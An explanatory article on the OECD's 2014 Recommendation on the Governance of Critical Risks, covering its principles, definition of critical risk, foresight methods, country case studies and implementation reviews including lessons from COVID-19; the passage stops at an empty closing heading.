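# The OECD Recommendation on the Governance of Critical Risks

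## What the Recommendation is and what it counts as a critical risk

The OECD Recommendation on the Governance of Critical Risks is a set of guidelines on how governments should identify, prepare for and manage the dangers that could do their country the most harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 member countries, and its Council, in which all members sit, adopted the Recommendation on 6 May 2014. The guidelines apply to dangers as varied as earthquakes, pandemics, terrorist attacks and smuggling. They do not mention artificial intelligence, which the OECD covers in a separate Recommendation. In January and February 2026, the OECD consulted the public on a draft revision.

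### Legal status and adherence

The OECD Council can adopt Decisions and Recommendations. A Decision binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, according to the notes in the OECD's *Recommandation du Conseil sur la gouvernance des risques majeurs* (2014), the official French version of the Recommendation on critical risks. Recommendations are not binding, but the OECD (2026) describes them as political commitments that Adherents, the states that have accepted them, are expected to do their best to carry out. About 180 Recommendations are in force.

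The wording suits that status. The English version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014) uses "should" for every action it recommends to governments, and it qualifies some provisions with phrases such as "to the extent that this is feasible". The only sanctions in the text are those a government would impose on its own local civil protection services if they fell below minimum standards.

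In Part X the Council instructs its Public Governance Committee to monitor how governments implement the Recommendation, report back within three years and keep reporting regularly after that. The first report covered 2014 to 2016. The OECD calls it the 2017 Report but says it reached the Council in 2018, after the deadline. The second, *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, came out in 2026. Between reports the OECD relies on peer review, in which officials from several countries examine one country's policies. Rolf Alter, then the OECD director in charge of the subject, said in a 2015 interview, Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Guidelines for National Resilience*, that nothing works better than drawing on other countries' experience of what has and has not worked. He was describing his own department's method, so he was not a disinterested judge.

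The Council also invited non-members to adhere, and Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia have done so. With all 38 OECD members, there are 41 Adherents. Colombia and Costa Rica, which Alter listed in 2015 among the countries the OECD was reaching out to, have since become members. Brazil, Russia, India and China have not adhered, though the OECD included their losses when it estimated the damage that prompted the Recommendation. Alter conceded that the guidelines depend on "quite sophisticated and well-functioning political and administrative systems", which many countries do not have.

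### Where it came from

The Recommendation grew out of more than a decade of OECD work on large-scale risk. From 2000 to 2002, the OECD's International Futures Programme, a unit for long-range studies, ran a project on emerging systemic risks. Representatives of 19 government departments, seven corporations and three international organisations supervised the project, which led to the OECD's April 2003 book *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century: An Agenda for Action*. According to the OECD's *Risk governance* page, the book concentrated on natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism.

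The same programme began a follow-up project in 2009, after the financial crisis, and published the report, *Future Global Shocks*, in August 2011. It covered a narrower subject, global shocks, which it defined as events that start rapidly and cause severe disruption on at least two continents. The report dealt with pandemics, financial crises, cyber risks and geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids. In a review titled *OECD, Future Global Shocks*, Marien praised the report's breadth of disciplines but objected that its focus on four cases left out others that deserved at least a mention, such as a huge volcanic eruption or the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

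Also in 2011, the OECD set up the High Level Risk Forum under the Public Governance Committee. The Forum brings together government officials, risk managers from companies, think tanks and civil society groups. In a submission to the British government, the OECD said the Forum aimed to produce principles for country risk management by 2014, which it did.

The OECD lists events that had meanwhile given governments reasons to want such principles, including the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan, the volcanic ash cloud over Europe, outbreaks of H1N1 and H5N1 influenza, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and several large terrorist attacks. Many of these did much of their damage far from where they began, by interrupting transport or supply chains. The OECD estimated that natural and man-made disasters caused nearly 1.5 trillion US dollars of damage over a decade in its member countries and the four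 large emerging economies combined.

Ministers adopted the text at the Council's annual meeting in Paris, with Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, as chair. Alter credited Abe with introducing the idea of resilience there. That seems generous, since *Future Global Shocks* had already included building "societal resilience" in its strategy three years earlier.

### The five principles

The substance of the Recommendation sits in Parts II to VI, each of which opens with one principle. (The OECD's later reviews usually number the principles 1 to 5, so that Principle 1 is Part II.)

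- **Part II:** Governments should deal with all the country's main dangers in one comprehensive system, which takes account of effects that spread across borders.
- **Part III:** They should build preparedness in advance, through foresight, risk assessment and financial planning for losses.
- **Part IV:** They should make households, businesses and international partners aware of critical risks, and encourage investment in preventing or reducing them.
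- **Part V:** They should develop crisis management that can adapt to the event, by coordinating resources across government and beyond it.
- **Part VI:** They should be open and accountable about decisions on risk, and keep learning from experience and science.

The OECD describes the aim as agreement on a mix of reducing risks, softening their effects and preparing for what remains, rather than preventing every harm. Choosing which risks to put first is therefore central, and governments need to know what counts as critical to make that choice.

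### What makes a risk critical

Part I of the Recommendation defines critical risks as threats and hazards "that pose the most strategically significant risk" because of their probability or likelihood and the national significance of the disruption they would cause. It gives examples of three kinds: sudden-onset events, such as earthquakes, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks; gradual-onset events, such as pandemics; and steady-state risks, which are always present, notably illicit trade and organised crime. The word "including" introduces these examples, so the list is not exhaustive.

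Earthquakes can easily qualify as critical risks because they strike in seconds, geologists can estimate roughly how often a region should expect one, and a bad one can overwhelm a country. But the strength of the shaking alone does not determine whether the risk is critical. A magnitude 8.2 earthquake off southern Mexico in 2017 killed 99 people, while the series that hit Türkiye in February 2023 killed more than 48,000 and displaced 3.3 million. The Council's definition of risk assessment covers both the hazard and the vulnerability of what is exposed to it, so a government cannot assess earthquake risk from seismic maps alone.

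Pandemics meet both criteria. Influenza pandemics have come every 25 to 30 years on average over three centuries, as Marien reports from *Future Global Shocks*, and by early 2023 COVID-19 had killed more than 3.26 million people in OECD countries alone. The label "gradual onset" is odd, because in 2011 the OECD had used pandemics as a case study of shocks that by definition arrive rapidly. Both descriptions are defensible, because a new virus takes weeks or months to spread through a population, which is slower than an earthquake but much faster than most government procurement. The choice of label matters little, since the Recommendation does not set separate duties for each speed of onset. The three kinds seem to be there mainly to stop governments from thinking only of sudden disasters.

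Organised crime fits the definition less well. It is already happening, so its likelihood is close to certain, and whether it counts as a critical risk depends almost entirely on how much harm it does to the nation. That harm is hard to compare with the harm from a flood, which has a known date and repair costs. The Council evidently recognised this difficulty, because in Part III it recommends that governments map illicit activities, partly to compare their level of risk with that from natural hazards.

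The Council set no numerical threshold for a critical risk, such as a minimum probability, death toll or share of national income, and gave no formula for combining likelihood with consequences. It did not define "national significance" either, though the preamble offers some guidance by mentioning damage to vital infrastructure, the environment, public finances and trust in government. This leaves room for events of very different scale. The OECD's table of nationally significant events from recent years, compiled from a survey of governments and its own research, includes both Türkiye's earthquakes and a tornado in Luxembourg that injured 19 people.

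The definition relies on a ranking instead of a threshold. "Most strategically significant" compares a risk with the others facing the same country. A danger can therefore be critical in a small state and minor in a large one, or drop down the ranking because something worse has appeared. Governments make this comparison through a national risk assessment, which the Council defines as a product or process that "assigns a value to risks" at national level to inform priorities. Each government decides how far down the ranking the critical risks extend.

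Risks are hardest to rank when they score very high on one criterion and very low on the other. By some estimates, a geomagnetic storm as strong as the one that disrupted telegraph networks in 1859 could cost several trillion dollars, but such a storm is very unlikely. The definition is compatible with ranking risks by probability multiplied by damage or by their worst possible outcome, and the two methods would produce different rankings.

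The two official versions, English and French, also differ. The French phrase is "un risque stratégique significatif" (a significant strategic risk), without "most", and critical risks are "risques majeurs" (major risks). Under the French wording, a danger would have to meet a vague threshold of seriousness. The rest of the text favours the English reading. In both versions, the Council recommends setting priorities and making trade-offs across the country's whole range of critical risks, which a government can only do by comparing them.

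### All hazards, across borders, with everyone involved

The Recommendation repeatedly uses three phrases that are easy to confuse. The all-hazards approach means that a government plans for natural, accidental and deliberate dangers within a single system. The transboundary approach concerns where the effects spread, and the whole-of-society approach concerns who does the work.

The Council defined the second and third terms but not the first. Specialists in emergency management use "all-hazards" to mean either that planners consider every type of hazard or that they build up functions that would be useful in almost any emergency. Both senses fit the Recommendation, under which governments should compare all hazards in one national risk assessment and identify the core capabilities, meaning the people and equipment, on which national preparedness depends. Alter explained the approach more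 simply, as one that does not distinguish between natural and man-made disasters.

"Transboundary" effects include those that cross national borders and those that spread from one economic sector, administration or community to another. A power cut that closes a hospital is therefore transboundary even if its effects stay within one town.

The whole-of-society approach involves everyone from individuals and businesses to charities and government departments, because governments do not have the means to handle critical risks alone. The OECD concluded this again from the pandemic, when private broadband networks kept offices and schools working and companies developed vaccines with public money. Under Part II, governments should also invite households and businesses to take more responsibility for their own safety. Alter mentioned buying insurance and investing in one's own house, but people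 who can afford neither will benefit less from the invitation.

The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline involved all three. The company shut down its fuel pipelines to contain the attack, and the shortages that followed led to an emergency declaration for 17 states and the Washington area. An all-hazards planner would have prepared for a loss of fuel whatever the cause, whether malware or a hurricane. The effects were transboundary because they spread from one firm's computers to drivers in many states. The response had to be whole-of-society because a private company ran the pipeline.

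### The argument over all-hazards planning

The case for all-hazards planning is much older than the Recommendation. *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), a paper from the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, challenged the habit of sorting disasters by physical cause, including the distinction between acts of God and human-made disasters, and proposed thinking about disasters in general terms. The practical argument is that most emergencies require much the same work, such as warning people, moving them to safety, keeping communications open and taking charge. Federal guidance in the United States follows this logic. As ASIS International's *Are You Prepared for All Hazards* (2009) explains, the core of an emergency plan covers the common functions, and separate annexes cover their use in particular events. Israel's hospitals similarly use the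 same principles for mass casualties, toxic releases and biological events, and change only what the hazard requires, such as isolation rooms or decontamination.

Saving money is the most often cited advantage of all-hazards planning, according to *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management*. A less obvious benefit is that planners can see where systems depend on each other. If the health ministry plans for epidemics and the energy ministry plans separately for storms, neither may notice that both plans rely on the same truck drivers. In Part II, the Council recommends an all-hazards approach "that identifies inter-dependencies between critical systems".

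Critics worry that a general plan will miss what is specific to one danger. *How to avoid a dangerous hazard in the all-hazards approach*, a briefing for businesses from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, granted before COVID-19 that preparing for a pandemic has something in common with preparing for earthquakes, hurricanes and terrorism. But it warned that the differences could ruin a company. One difference is that a pandemic can reduce the outside help that emergency plans usually count on. The OECD observed in *Future Global Shocks* that when many countries are managing their own crises at once, they have far less to lend their neighbours. Terrorism also fits awkwardly into a general plan, and *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning* adds that the phrase "all-hazards" can itself create a false sense of security.

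*Terrorism, Disasters and Security* warns that too much emphasis on one danger, terrorism, leads to the neglect of other hazards. In *A disaster by any other name*, Penta, Kendra and colleagues (2021) drew on the experience of COVID-19 to support the all-hazards approach rather than separate planning for disease.

The two sides differ less than they seem to, because hardly anyone proposes a general plan with no hazard-specific annexes. The useful question is which hazards need one. *Hazard-specific plans*, a page of course material from Charles Sturt University, gives workable criteria: a hazard needs its own plan if it is unusually complex, involves many organisations that do not normally handle emergencies, or is understood well enough by experts to plan for in detail. Such a plan adds to the general one and has to connect with it. The Recommendation is consistent with this, since alongside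 its all-hazards provisions it has separate ones on human threats, covering intelligence networks and the detection of terrorist plots.

A more serious weakness is how governments have applied the idea. In its 2026 review, the OECD found that most national strategies now take an all-hazards approach, but that most Adherents have not set out and developed the core capabilities that major disasters commonly require. Those shared capabilities were the main reason for planning this way, and without them it is hard to see where the savings would come from.

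## Risk anticipation and foresight

Part III of the Recommendation covers what governments should do before anything goes wrong. The OECD Council recommends that they develop a risk anticipation capacity "linked directly to decision making". This includes horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new risks), risk assessment and early warning. The results should reach decision makers in time for them to act.

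Governments should also update their national risk assessment periodically to account for new events, lessons and priorities. As part of this process, they should investigate losses as soon as possible after a disaster. The Council set no interval for these updates. A 2013 European Union decision requires member states to review their assessments at least every three years, while Israel uses a five-year cycle.

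Part III also deals with cascading effects, in which one failure causes the next. It recommends that governments keep inventories of exposed people and assets by location, and look for links between risks and the order in which events might unfold. Location matters because a flood that reaches an electricity substation can stop a water pump many miles from the river. The Council noted that this work requires cooperation across sectors and even countries.

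The financial provisions concern contingent liabilities, which are costs a government must pay only if a particular event occurs. A state that has always paid to rebuild flooded homes has such a liability, whether or not its accounts show it. Under Part III, governments should estimate these liabilities, disclose them in the national budget and, where feasible, agree the rules for compensation before an emergency. They should also consider how losses would fall on households, businesses and insurers. Highly exposed areas should have a mix of insurance and money set aside in advance.

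Ireland's experience shows how quickly a government can use up a reserve. According to the OECD's *Country case study* on Ireland, the government put €1.5 billion into a new contingency fund in November 2019 and withdrew the same amount in October 2020 to pay for its response to COVID-19. The reserve served its purpose, but it would have had little left for a second large shock in 2021. The government added to the fund again in 2022 and 2023.

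### Ranking risks in a national assessment

In a national risk assessment, officials often plot each risk on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, and attend first to the risks that score high on both. The practice is common, and the OECD's *National risk assessments* compares the assessments of twenty member countries.

To place a risk on the grid, assessors need a specific scenario, because floods, for example, range from a wet cellar to a ruined city. Ireland's assessors use a reasonable worst-case scenario. RTÉ's *Here are the top 5 risks facing Ireland in the coming years* reports that for a disruption of critical supply chains, they chose a rapid escalation of regional conflict. Groups of experts, trained beforehand to score consistently, judge how probable the scenario is and how much harm it would do. Each key risk also has a confidence level, which reflects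 how much good data the experts had.

The grid works best for dangers with a long record. For others, plausibility is a useful addition. Part III says governments should understand risks "in terms of their potential likelihood, plausibility and impacts". The Council did not define plausibility, but the word would be redundant if it meant the same as likelihood. The natural reading is that an event is plausible if there is a believable way for it to happen. Someone who knows where a nuclear plant and its backup generators are can see how a tsunami might disable the plant, without knowing whether to expect this once in a thousand years or once in ten thousand.

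The definition of a critical risk in Part I mentions only "probability or likelihood". A government could therefore study a plausible danger under Part III but have no way to place it in the ranking that determines whether it is critical.

Ireland leaves emerging risks off the grid. Its defence department describes them as "not yet ready for full risk assessment", and the department responsible for each one monitors it instead. The OECD criticised this as a "time-silo bias", because it treats "emerging" as if it meant "distant", when a new danger can arrive within days. The OECD also pointed out that each group of Irish experts looked for new risks within its own specialism, and so could miss a risk that spans several. Both criticisms seem fair, but the OECD could not offer a simple replacement for the grid, and Irish officials would have to learn whole disciplines to use the alternatives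 it mentions.

### Exploring futures without ranking them

Foresight is one of the main ways to think about risks that have no reliable probability. Its users describe several possible futures and ask what they would need to do in each, without deciding which is most likely. In a report on global collaboration and its own role, the OECD described three possible worlds in 2035: Multitrack World, Virtual Worlds and Vulnerable World. It presented them as a fraction of the possibilities and as a kind of rehearsal. If officials found that a policy would fail in two of the three, that would be useful to know even without an estimate of how likely each world is.

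Polchar (2024), in *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, set out a method of this kind for governments. It begins with horizon scanning for weak signals, using sources that risk managers often neglect, such as patents, forecasts pooled from many people and the output of generative AI. The next stage uses two established techniques to explore consequences:

- **Futures wheel:** Participants write a change in the middle of a page, its direct effects in a ring around it, and the effects of those effects in a further ring. If the change is the spread of electric cars, the inner ring might include battery fires in underground car parks, and the outer ring damage to the buildings above.
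- **Cross-impact analysis:** Participants take a list of possible events and judge, pair by pair, whether one would make the other more or less likely.

Polchar then sets the risks in several imagined contexts, called "Risk-Worlds", to explore how they might appear and interact in each. The method stresses understanding a risk "at source", including the vulnerabilities and connections that make it dangerous. This fits well with Part III's provisions on cascading effects. *Mapping emerging critical risks*, a companion paper Polchar wrote with Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria, covers the risks themselves, which are as different as resource shortages and cyberattacks.

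Without a ranking, a finance ministry cannot tell from a set of scenarios what to fund first. Foresight can identify more risks and describe unfamiliar ones, but someone still has to compare them before the ministry allocates money.

### The 2024 Framework

The OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* (2024) tried to connect these methods to ordinary government. The OECD's survey of how governments carried out the Recommendation had shown that anticipating crises was a key challenge. Members of the High Level Risk Forum welcomed the Framework at their 13th meeting and, according to the OECD, practised horizon scanning together there.

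The Framework repeats the 2014 definition of a critical risk and adds that an emerging critical risk must also be new, or be a familiar risk that is "evolving due to new or unfamiliar conditions". This is awkward because a danger must already rank among the most significant by likelihood and consequences to qualify, and both are often unknown when a danger is new.

The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* describes the seven steps:

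1. Identify emerging risks early.
2. Assess them and share the information with those who need it.
3. Assess how well the government could manage them, and find the gaps.
4. Develop recommendations and put them in order of priority.
5. Hold exercises to test preparedness.
6. Write strategic plans that can change as the risk does.
7. Implement the recommendations by building them into policy and budgets.

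Only the first two steps are about understanding the risk. The exercises come before the plans because they are meant to test whether the gaps are real and the proposed solutions work.

### Four governments on the OECD's scale

The OECD study *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, by Polchar and Alfonzo Santamaria, then compared four members' practices with the Framework. It drew on documents, an online questionnaire and interviews with officials in Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States. The Irish and American interviews took place between July and November 2024.

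The study rates each country on each step, using five levels. A "nascent" government reacts case by case. A "progressing" government has taken some of the measures in the Framework, and an "established" one has taken them all and made them part of its normal risk management. A "leading" government also measures how well its practices work. A "pioneering" one looks further ahead, to new technology and closer work with other countries and partners outside government.

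The OECD built the rating scale from its own Framework, so a high rating means that a country does what the OECD recommends, but not necessarily that it catches more risks. Much of the evidence came from the agencies under review, and some cases rest on few interviews, with three for Ireland, two for the United States and a single group interview for Korea. The American case covers only homeland security. The OECD calls the scale a starting point for analysis and accepts that the findings will not generalise until researchers have repeated the work in more countries.

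Israel was rated highest, at "leading" or above on most steps. According to the OECD's *Country case study* on Israel, the National Emergency Management Authority combines threat assessments from ministries, the military and other agencies into one list of priorities. The authority has no statutory power over ministries, so it takes the list to the cabinet, whose approval makes the list binding on them. The authority also writes reference scenarios that ministries must prepare for. One official said that the health ministry's intelligence unit had noticed something suspicious in December 2019, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

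That is an insider's account of one success. Israel's military intelligence branch, which the OECD lists as a contributor to this system, failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The "leading to pioneering" rating for identifying risks therefore describes Israel's procedures and is a poor guide to how often they work.

The other three countries scored lower:

| Step | Ireland | Korea | United States |
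|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risks | Leading | Established to leading | Progressing |
| 2. Assess and share | Established to leading | Established | Progressing |
| 3. Find gaps in management | Established | Established | Progressing to established |
| 4. Recommend and prioritise | Progressing | Progressing to established | Progressing |
| 5. Hold exercises | Nascent | Progressing to established | Progressing |
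| 6. Write flexible plans | Insufficient data | Disputed | Progressing |
| 7. Implement | Progressing | Disputed | Progressing |

Two entries are marked "disputed" because the OECD's case study of Korea is inconsistent. Its text rates the country as "progressing" on planning and implementation, but its summary table gives "progressing" to "established" for both. With either rating, Ireland and Korea are better at finding new risks than at acting on them.

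### Korea after the Itaewon disaster

In October 2022, 159 people died in a crowd crush in Itaewon, a district of Seoul. According to the OECD's *Country case study* on Korea, safety protocols did not adequately account for the combination of a dense city, a public event and the movement of the crowd. Crowd crushes are an old danger, so this one counts as an emerging risk only because of the conditions in which it occurred. The government responded with a reform plan meant to find risks before they caused disasters, and set up a Centre for Risk Identification and Assessment in its disaster research institute.

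The centre first searches for risks in police and fire reports, news, cases from abroad, large datasets and surveys of firefighters, police officers and coast guards. Twice a year it brings together researchers, local governments and private experts to choose the risks most likely to grow into large disasters. By October 2024 the centre had identified 26 candidate risks. One was electric vehicle battery fires, which are hard to extinguish in enclosed spaces and could cause older parking structures to collapse.

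A committee of 16 experts and four officials from the emergency services then judges the likelihood and impact of each candidate. They use the Delphi method, in which members give estimates, see anonymous feedback from the others, and revise their estimates over several rounds. The centre also sorts risks into three categories named after animals. "Black swans" are rare and severe, "black elephants" are more probable and foreseeable but still hard to deal with, and "black jellyfish" are well known but build up unnoticed. The committee has not written down its criteria, and the OECD warned that its consensus could result from groupthink.

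The centre reviews the relevant laws and response procedures to find gaps in management. It sends draft reports to the agencies concerned, which comment several times before publication. The recommendations on electric vehicles included training, public education and guidelines for each type of facility. The interior ministry ranks recommendations by criteria such as urgency and readiness, but the government as a whole has no formal system for doing so.

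Korea's 2023 exercises, part of a series called READY Korea, concentrated on places that had already suffered familiar natural disasters. Officials expected the 2024 exercises to include a crowd crush and an electric-vehicle fire. Elsewhere in the study, the OECD writes as if both scenarios were already part of Korea's training, but its more detailed account shows only that officials expected them to be. The electric-vehicle fire is the better test of the new system because the centre identified that risk itself, whereas the crowd crush repeats the disaster that led to the centre's creation.

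The evidence is weakest for plans and implementation. In its summary, the OECD states that Korea includes emerging risks in its five-year safety plans, but in the main text it describes this as a future development and reports finding no regular strategic plans for managing these risks. The interior ministry writes to agencies every six months to ask about progress. Agencies do not have to comply, although the reminders have led to some changes in regulation.

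The published list also shows how loosely a government can apply the word "critical", since it includes skin infections from warmer seas and pleasure boat accidents. The OECD admits that some of the risks do not threaten many lives or vital infrastructure, yet it praises Korea for a definition aligned with its own. A broad list is sensible for noticing risks early, but it makes it harder to persuade a budget office that every item deserves funding.

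### From warning to budget

The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* finds that all four countries have difficulty moving from identifying a risk to managing it. The difficulty often begins when nobody owns the risk. Ireland's prime minister's department publishes an assessment almost every year that deliberately leaves out priorities, recommendations and owners. The defence department's separate assessment does assign each risk to a lead department, but a senior official said that the centre had no "reach" into departments to see how they forecast new risks. The official was also unsure how a government could rehearse for a new risk.

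In the United States, the obstacle is partly incentives. An official told the OECD that leaders hesitate to take on a new risk without extra resources because they may be blamed if things go wrong. The OECD's *Country case study* on the United States found that the Department of Homeland Security had no office responsible for assessing risk across the whole field, and no direct process connecting such assessments to strategy, policy and budgets. A pilot project with the research organisation RAND took three to four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks. Work can move much faster when a risk already worries senior leaders. Officials recommended improvements after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but these became a high priority only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

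Israel has gone furthest in closing the gap. Its energy ministry compares each reference scenario with the minimum service it has to maintain, and writes plans to make up the difference. If a new need appears between budgets, the emergency authority can support a ministry's request to the finance ministry. But money is still hard to get. An official who told decision-makers that climate change had made historical weather data a poor basis for planning said they "don't like it because then they do the calculation" and find that a new system might cost a million dollars.

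The financial provisions of Part III could help here. If the national budget showed what the state would owe after a disaster, ministers could compare the cost of a new system with that of keeping the old one.

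## Preparedness, crisis response and what governments have done

Part IV of the Recommendation covers spending by households, businesses and the state to reduce damage from disasters. The OECD Council recommends a mix of structural and non-structural measures. Structural measures are engineering works such as dams, dykes and avalanche barriers. Non-structural measures reduce exposure or vulnerability through planning, and include building codes, early warning systems and limits on land use, which can keep people from building houses in flood-prone areas.

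Under Part IV, governments should also use fiscal policy and regulation to promote spare capacity, diversification and back-up systems in critical infrastructure. There is a good case for state action because spare capacity costs money every year and earns little until something breaks, so a company that competes on price has a reason to cut it. Governments should also give the operators of essential networks standards and toolkits for business continuity, which means keeping services running through a shock. Small businesses need only take measures in proportion to their size.

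Under the provisions on risk communication, governments should do more than issue warnings. They should hold a two-way conversation with the public, explain in advance what to do in an emergency, and teach resilience in schools. They should also combine this information with incentives and practical tools, since a family that learns its house may flood still has to pay for a flood barrier.

### Known hazards and unforeseen crises

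Under Part V, governments should prepare for known hazards with standard procedures, emergency plans and regular drills, and add flexible resources for unforeseen events. A flood plan can name the roads that will close and the school that will shelter evacuees, but for an unforeseen crisis a government can only prepare things that would help in many situations, such as trained staff, emergency powers and a quick way to bring in experts.

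Some governments have built this flexibility into their organisation. The OECD reports that Luxembourg sets up crisis cells with working groups that it can expand or close as events change. In March 2020, Poland created a COVID-19 mapping system that showed officials where people were in quarantine and which hospital beds were free. The government later adapted it to track refugees from Ukraine and monitor fuel reserves.

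Leaders also need to understand an unfamiliar crisis before they can direct these resources well. Part V therefore includes sense making, which means working out what is happening, how it may develop, which of society's core values are under threat and what remains uncertain. During the pandemic, Austria's government relied on GECKO, a commission of scientists and other experts, for this work. GECKO published its assessments and usually gave advice every two weeks because new variants kept changing the situation.

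When a crisis is too large for the ordinary emergency services, one authority should be responsible for drawing on other departments, companies, universities and volunteers. Help can also come from abroad, as in 2022, when other European Union countries stationed firefighters in Greece before the wildfire season began. Part V ends by recommending that governments rebuild in ways that reduce future vulnerability and spend recovery money transparently enough to prevent corruption. Three years after the United States passed its main COVID-19 relief law, investigators had pursued 975 tax and money-laundering cases involving $3.2 billion of alleged fraud.

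### Accountability and learning

Under Part VI, governments should be open about their decisions on risk. They should give the public access to risk information and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. Where intelligence has to stay secret, they should still share their methods. They should also choose explicitly which risks to put first, and review each disaster to improve their plans.

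Accountability and learning can conflict, because people who expect blame have a reason to keep quiet. The OECD describes two contrasting ways of handling this. eMARS, a European database of major chemical accidents, omits company names and locations to encourage full and accurate reports. New Zealand set up a Royal Commission after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch to examine, among other things, whether public agencies had been at fault. The commission issued more than 47 summonses to current and former public employees, who had to give evidence under oath or affirmation. The government agreed in principle to all 44 of the commission's recommendations.

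The Council did not choose between these approaches, and probably did not need to. Anonymous reports suit accidents that recur in many factories, where the main aim is to spot a pattern. An inquiry with legal powers is better for a rare event that officials might have been able to prevent.

### The two implementation reviews

Both implementation reviews rely mainly on governments' own reports about themselves. The first, the OECD's *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2018), drew on a 2016 survey of 34 countries, according to Marsh McLennan's *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risk*. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, took part in the project throughout as a partner of the High Level Risk Forum.

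The OECD's first review, published less than two years before COVID-19 arrived, found strong implementation in three of the five areas, but gaps in reducing disaster risk, especially for critical infrastructure, and in learning from past crises. It also concluded that, with a few exceptions, governments could stop disasters from spreading to the economy as a whole, a conclusion quoted in the second review.

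For the 2026 review, the OECD ran two surveys between 2022 and 2025, one on critical risks in general and one on infrastructure. The OECD again gives the number of responding countries as 34, but the chapters on crisis management and accountability report answers from only 27, and from 26 on some questions. The figures in those chapters therefore cover about two-thirds of the 41 Adherents.

More governments now report having a national strategy for critical risks, and significantly more report having a national risk assessment. Few governments published a national risk register in 2016, but the OECD says this is now common. All 27 governments now report offering crisis management training to decision makers, up from 22 before COVID-19, and 24 report having arrangements for bringing in scientific and other expert advice.

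These gains are mostly in documents and procedures, which are the easiest things to count in a survey. A government can offer training that few ministers attend, and the OECD still recommends that political leaders take part in it more often.

The OECD also found declines, including less support for public research on emerging risks and less research and modelling on how critical risks affect each other, even though the first review had called for more attention to both. This is worrying for the preparations in Part V, because a government that studies only familiar dangers will face more unexpected events. Local risk assessments, consultation with outside groups and two-way communication with the public also became less common.

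Three of the declines come with figures for both surveys:

| Practice | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed risk policies after a disaster | 26 of 36 (72%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Published the results of such reviews | 21 of 34 (62%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Shared information on terrorist threats with infrastructure operators | 17 of 36 (47%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The drop in post-disaster reviews may be smaller than it looks. Fewer countries answered the second time, and those that dropped out may have been more likely to carry out reviews. If all 27 later respondents had also answered in 2016, and the nine countries that dropped out had all carried out reviews then, the fall among those 27 would be from 17 countries to 15. The later question also concerned crises other than COVID-19, and only 18 governments reported having had one, so most of the countries that had such a crisis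 may have reviewed it.

Governments' use of the findings is a clearer weakness. Fourteen governments revise emergency plans in response, but only nine track whether anyone carries out the recommendations. The lessons are also mostly about rescue work and coordination, and seldom about recovery or rebuilding.

Accountability is weaker still. Only 12 of the 27 governments have a body responsible for it. Six reported that their body can hold formal inquiries and summon witnesses, and one reported that its body can fine an agency. These bodies mostly investigate poor preparation or response, and rarely a failure to prevent the disaster. Most governments implicitly leave accountability to elections. Elections are an imprecise way to hold governments accountable for disasters, since voters judge a government on everything at once, and the ministers who neglected a dyke may have left office years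 before it fails.

### COVID-19 as a test

The pandemic struck every Adherent at about the same time, which made it an unusually good test of their preparations. All but one of the governments surveyed had assessed a human pandemic as a critical risk, and 24 of the 27 had a response plan. But most plans assumed influenza, which 21 governments had assessed, while only seven had assessed a coronavirus.

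This affected how well the plans worked. Nearly all of them covered quarantine, isolation and vaccines, but about a third of governments found those measures less useful than general provisions, such as communication across government and advice to the public. This is some evidence for preparing capacities that do not depend on a particular scenario, although it rests on governments' opinions of their own plans. Many plans also lacked measures that any fast-spreading virus would have required. Few covered travel restrictions, screening travellers or bringing citizens home, even though the World Health Organization had issued extensive guidance on them.

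Rehearsals had similar gaps. More than two-thirds of governments had practised their pandemic plans, but only two-fifths of those included ministers and fewer than a third included the head of government. Trade unions took part least often, so planners had little chance to hear from the nurses, drivers and shop workers who would have to keep working. Fewer than half of governments had practised explaining their measures to the public, and fewer still had practised obtaining scientific advice, both of which became regular, sometimes daily, work in 2020.

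Governments had identified the risk, but their most important failure was in acting on it. The OECD found that they had trouble turning their assessments into costly decisions about stockpiles, alternative suppliers and spare production capacity, the kinds of reserves that Part IV recommends. Latvia's State Audit Office found in 2022 that requests for money to fill the country's material reserves had gone unmet for four years. During the pandemic, the government had to obtain protective equipment through the defence sector instead. The OECD saw the same difficulty in the gas and fuel shortages that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

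Secrecy may have contributed. Before the pandemic, 21 governments shared their assessments with officials across government, but only 11 shared them with voluntary organisations, many of which had a role in the response. The OECD suggests that a wider audience might have asked whether the assessments underestimated the harm. That is plausible, but nobody can know whether such questions would have led to larger budgets.

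Korea did better, having made 48 policy reforms after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. By November 2020 it had about 600 screening and testing centres and could process 110,000 tests a day. It avoided business closures and stay-at-home orders until late 2020, by which time most other OECD members had used them. Korea is a better example of learning from experience than of foresight, since it had recently had a smaller coronavirus outbreak. Twenty of the 27 governments had reviewed their plans after outbreaks such as MERS, Zika and Ebola, but many still lacked sufficient capacity when COVID-19 came.

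Governments were better at improvising. Nearly all Adherents quickly expanded remote medical consultations, often by changing the rules on payment and prescriptions. The United States and the United Kingdom let final-year medical students do work that normally requires a professional licence. Most governments also created new committees to coordinate particular measures, which improved communication between sectors but made it less clear who was responsible for what. In 20 of the 27 countries, the government could requisition private resources, a power the Council had not included in the Recommendation.

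Governments largely left the crisis management system out of the recovery. The OECD thought they risked missing a chance to use the money they spent on rebuilding their economies to prepare for the next crisis as well. The European Union's recovery fund alone was worth 750 billion euros.

### Whether the Recommendation made a difference

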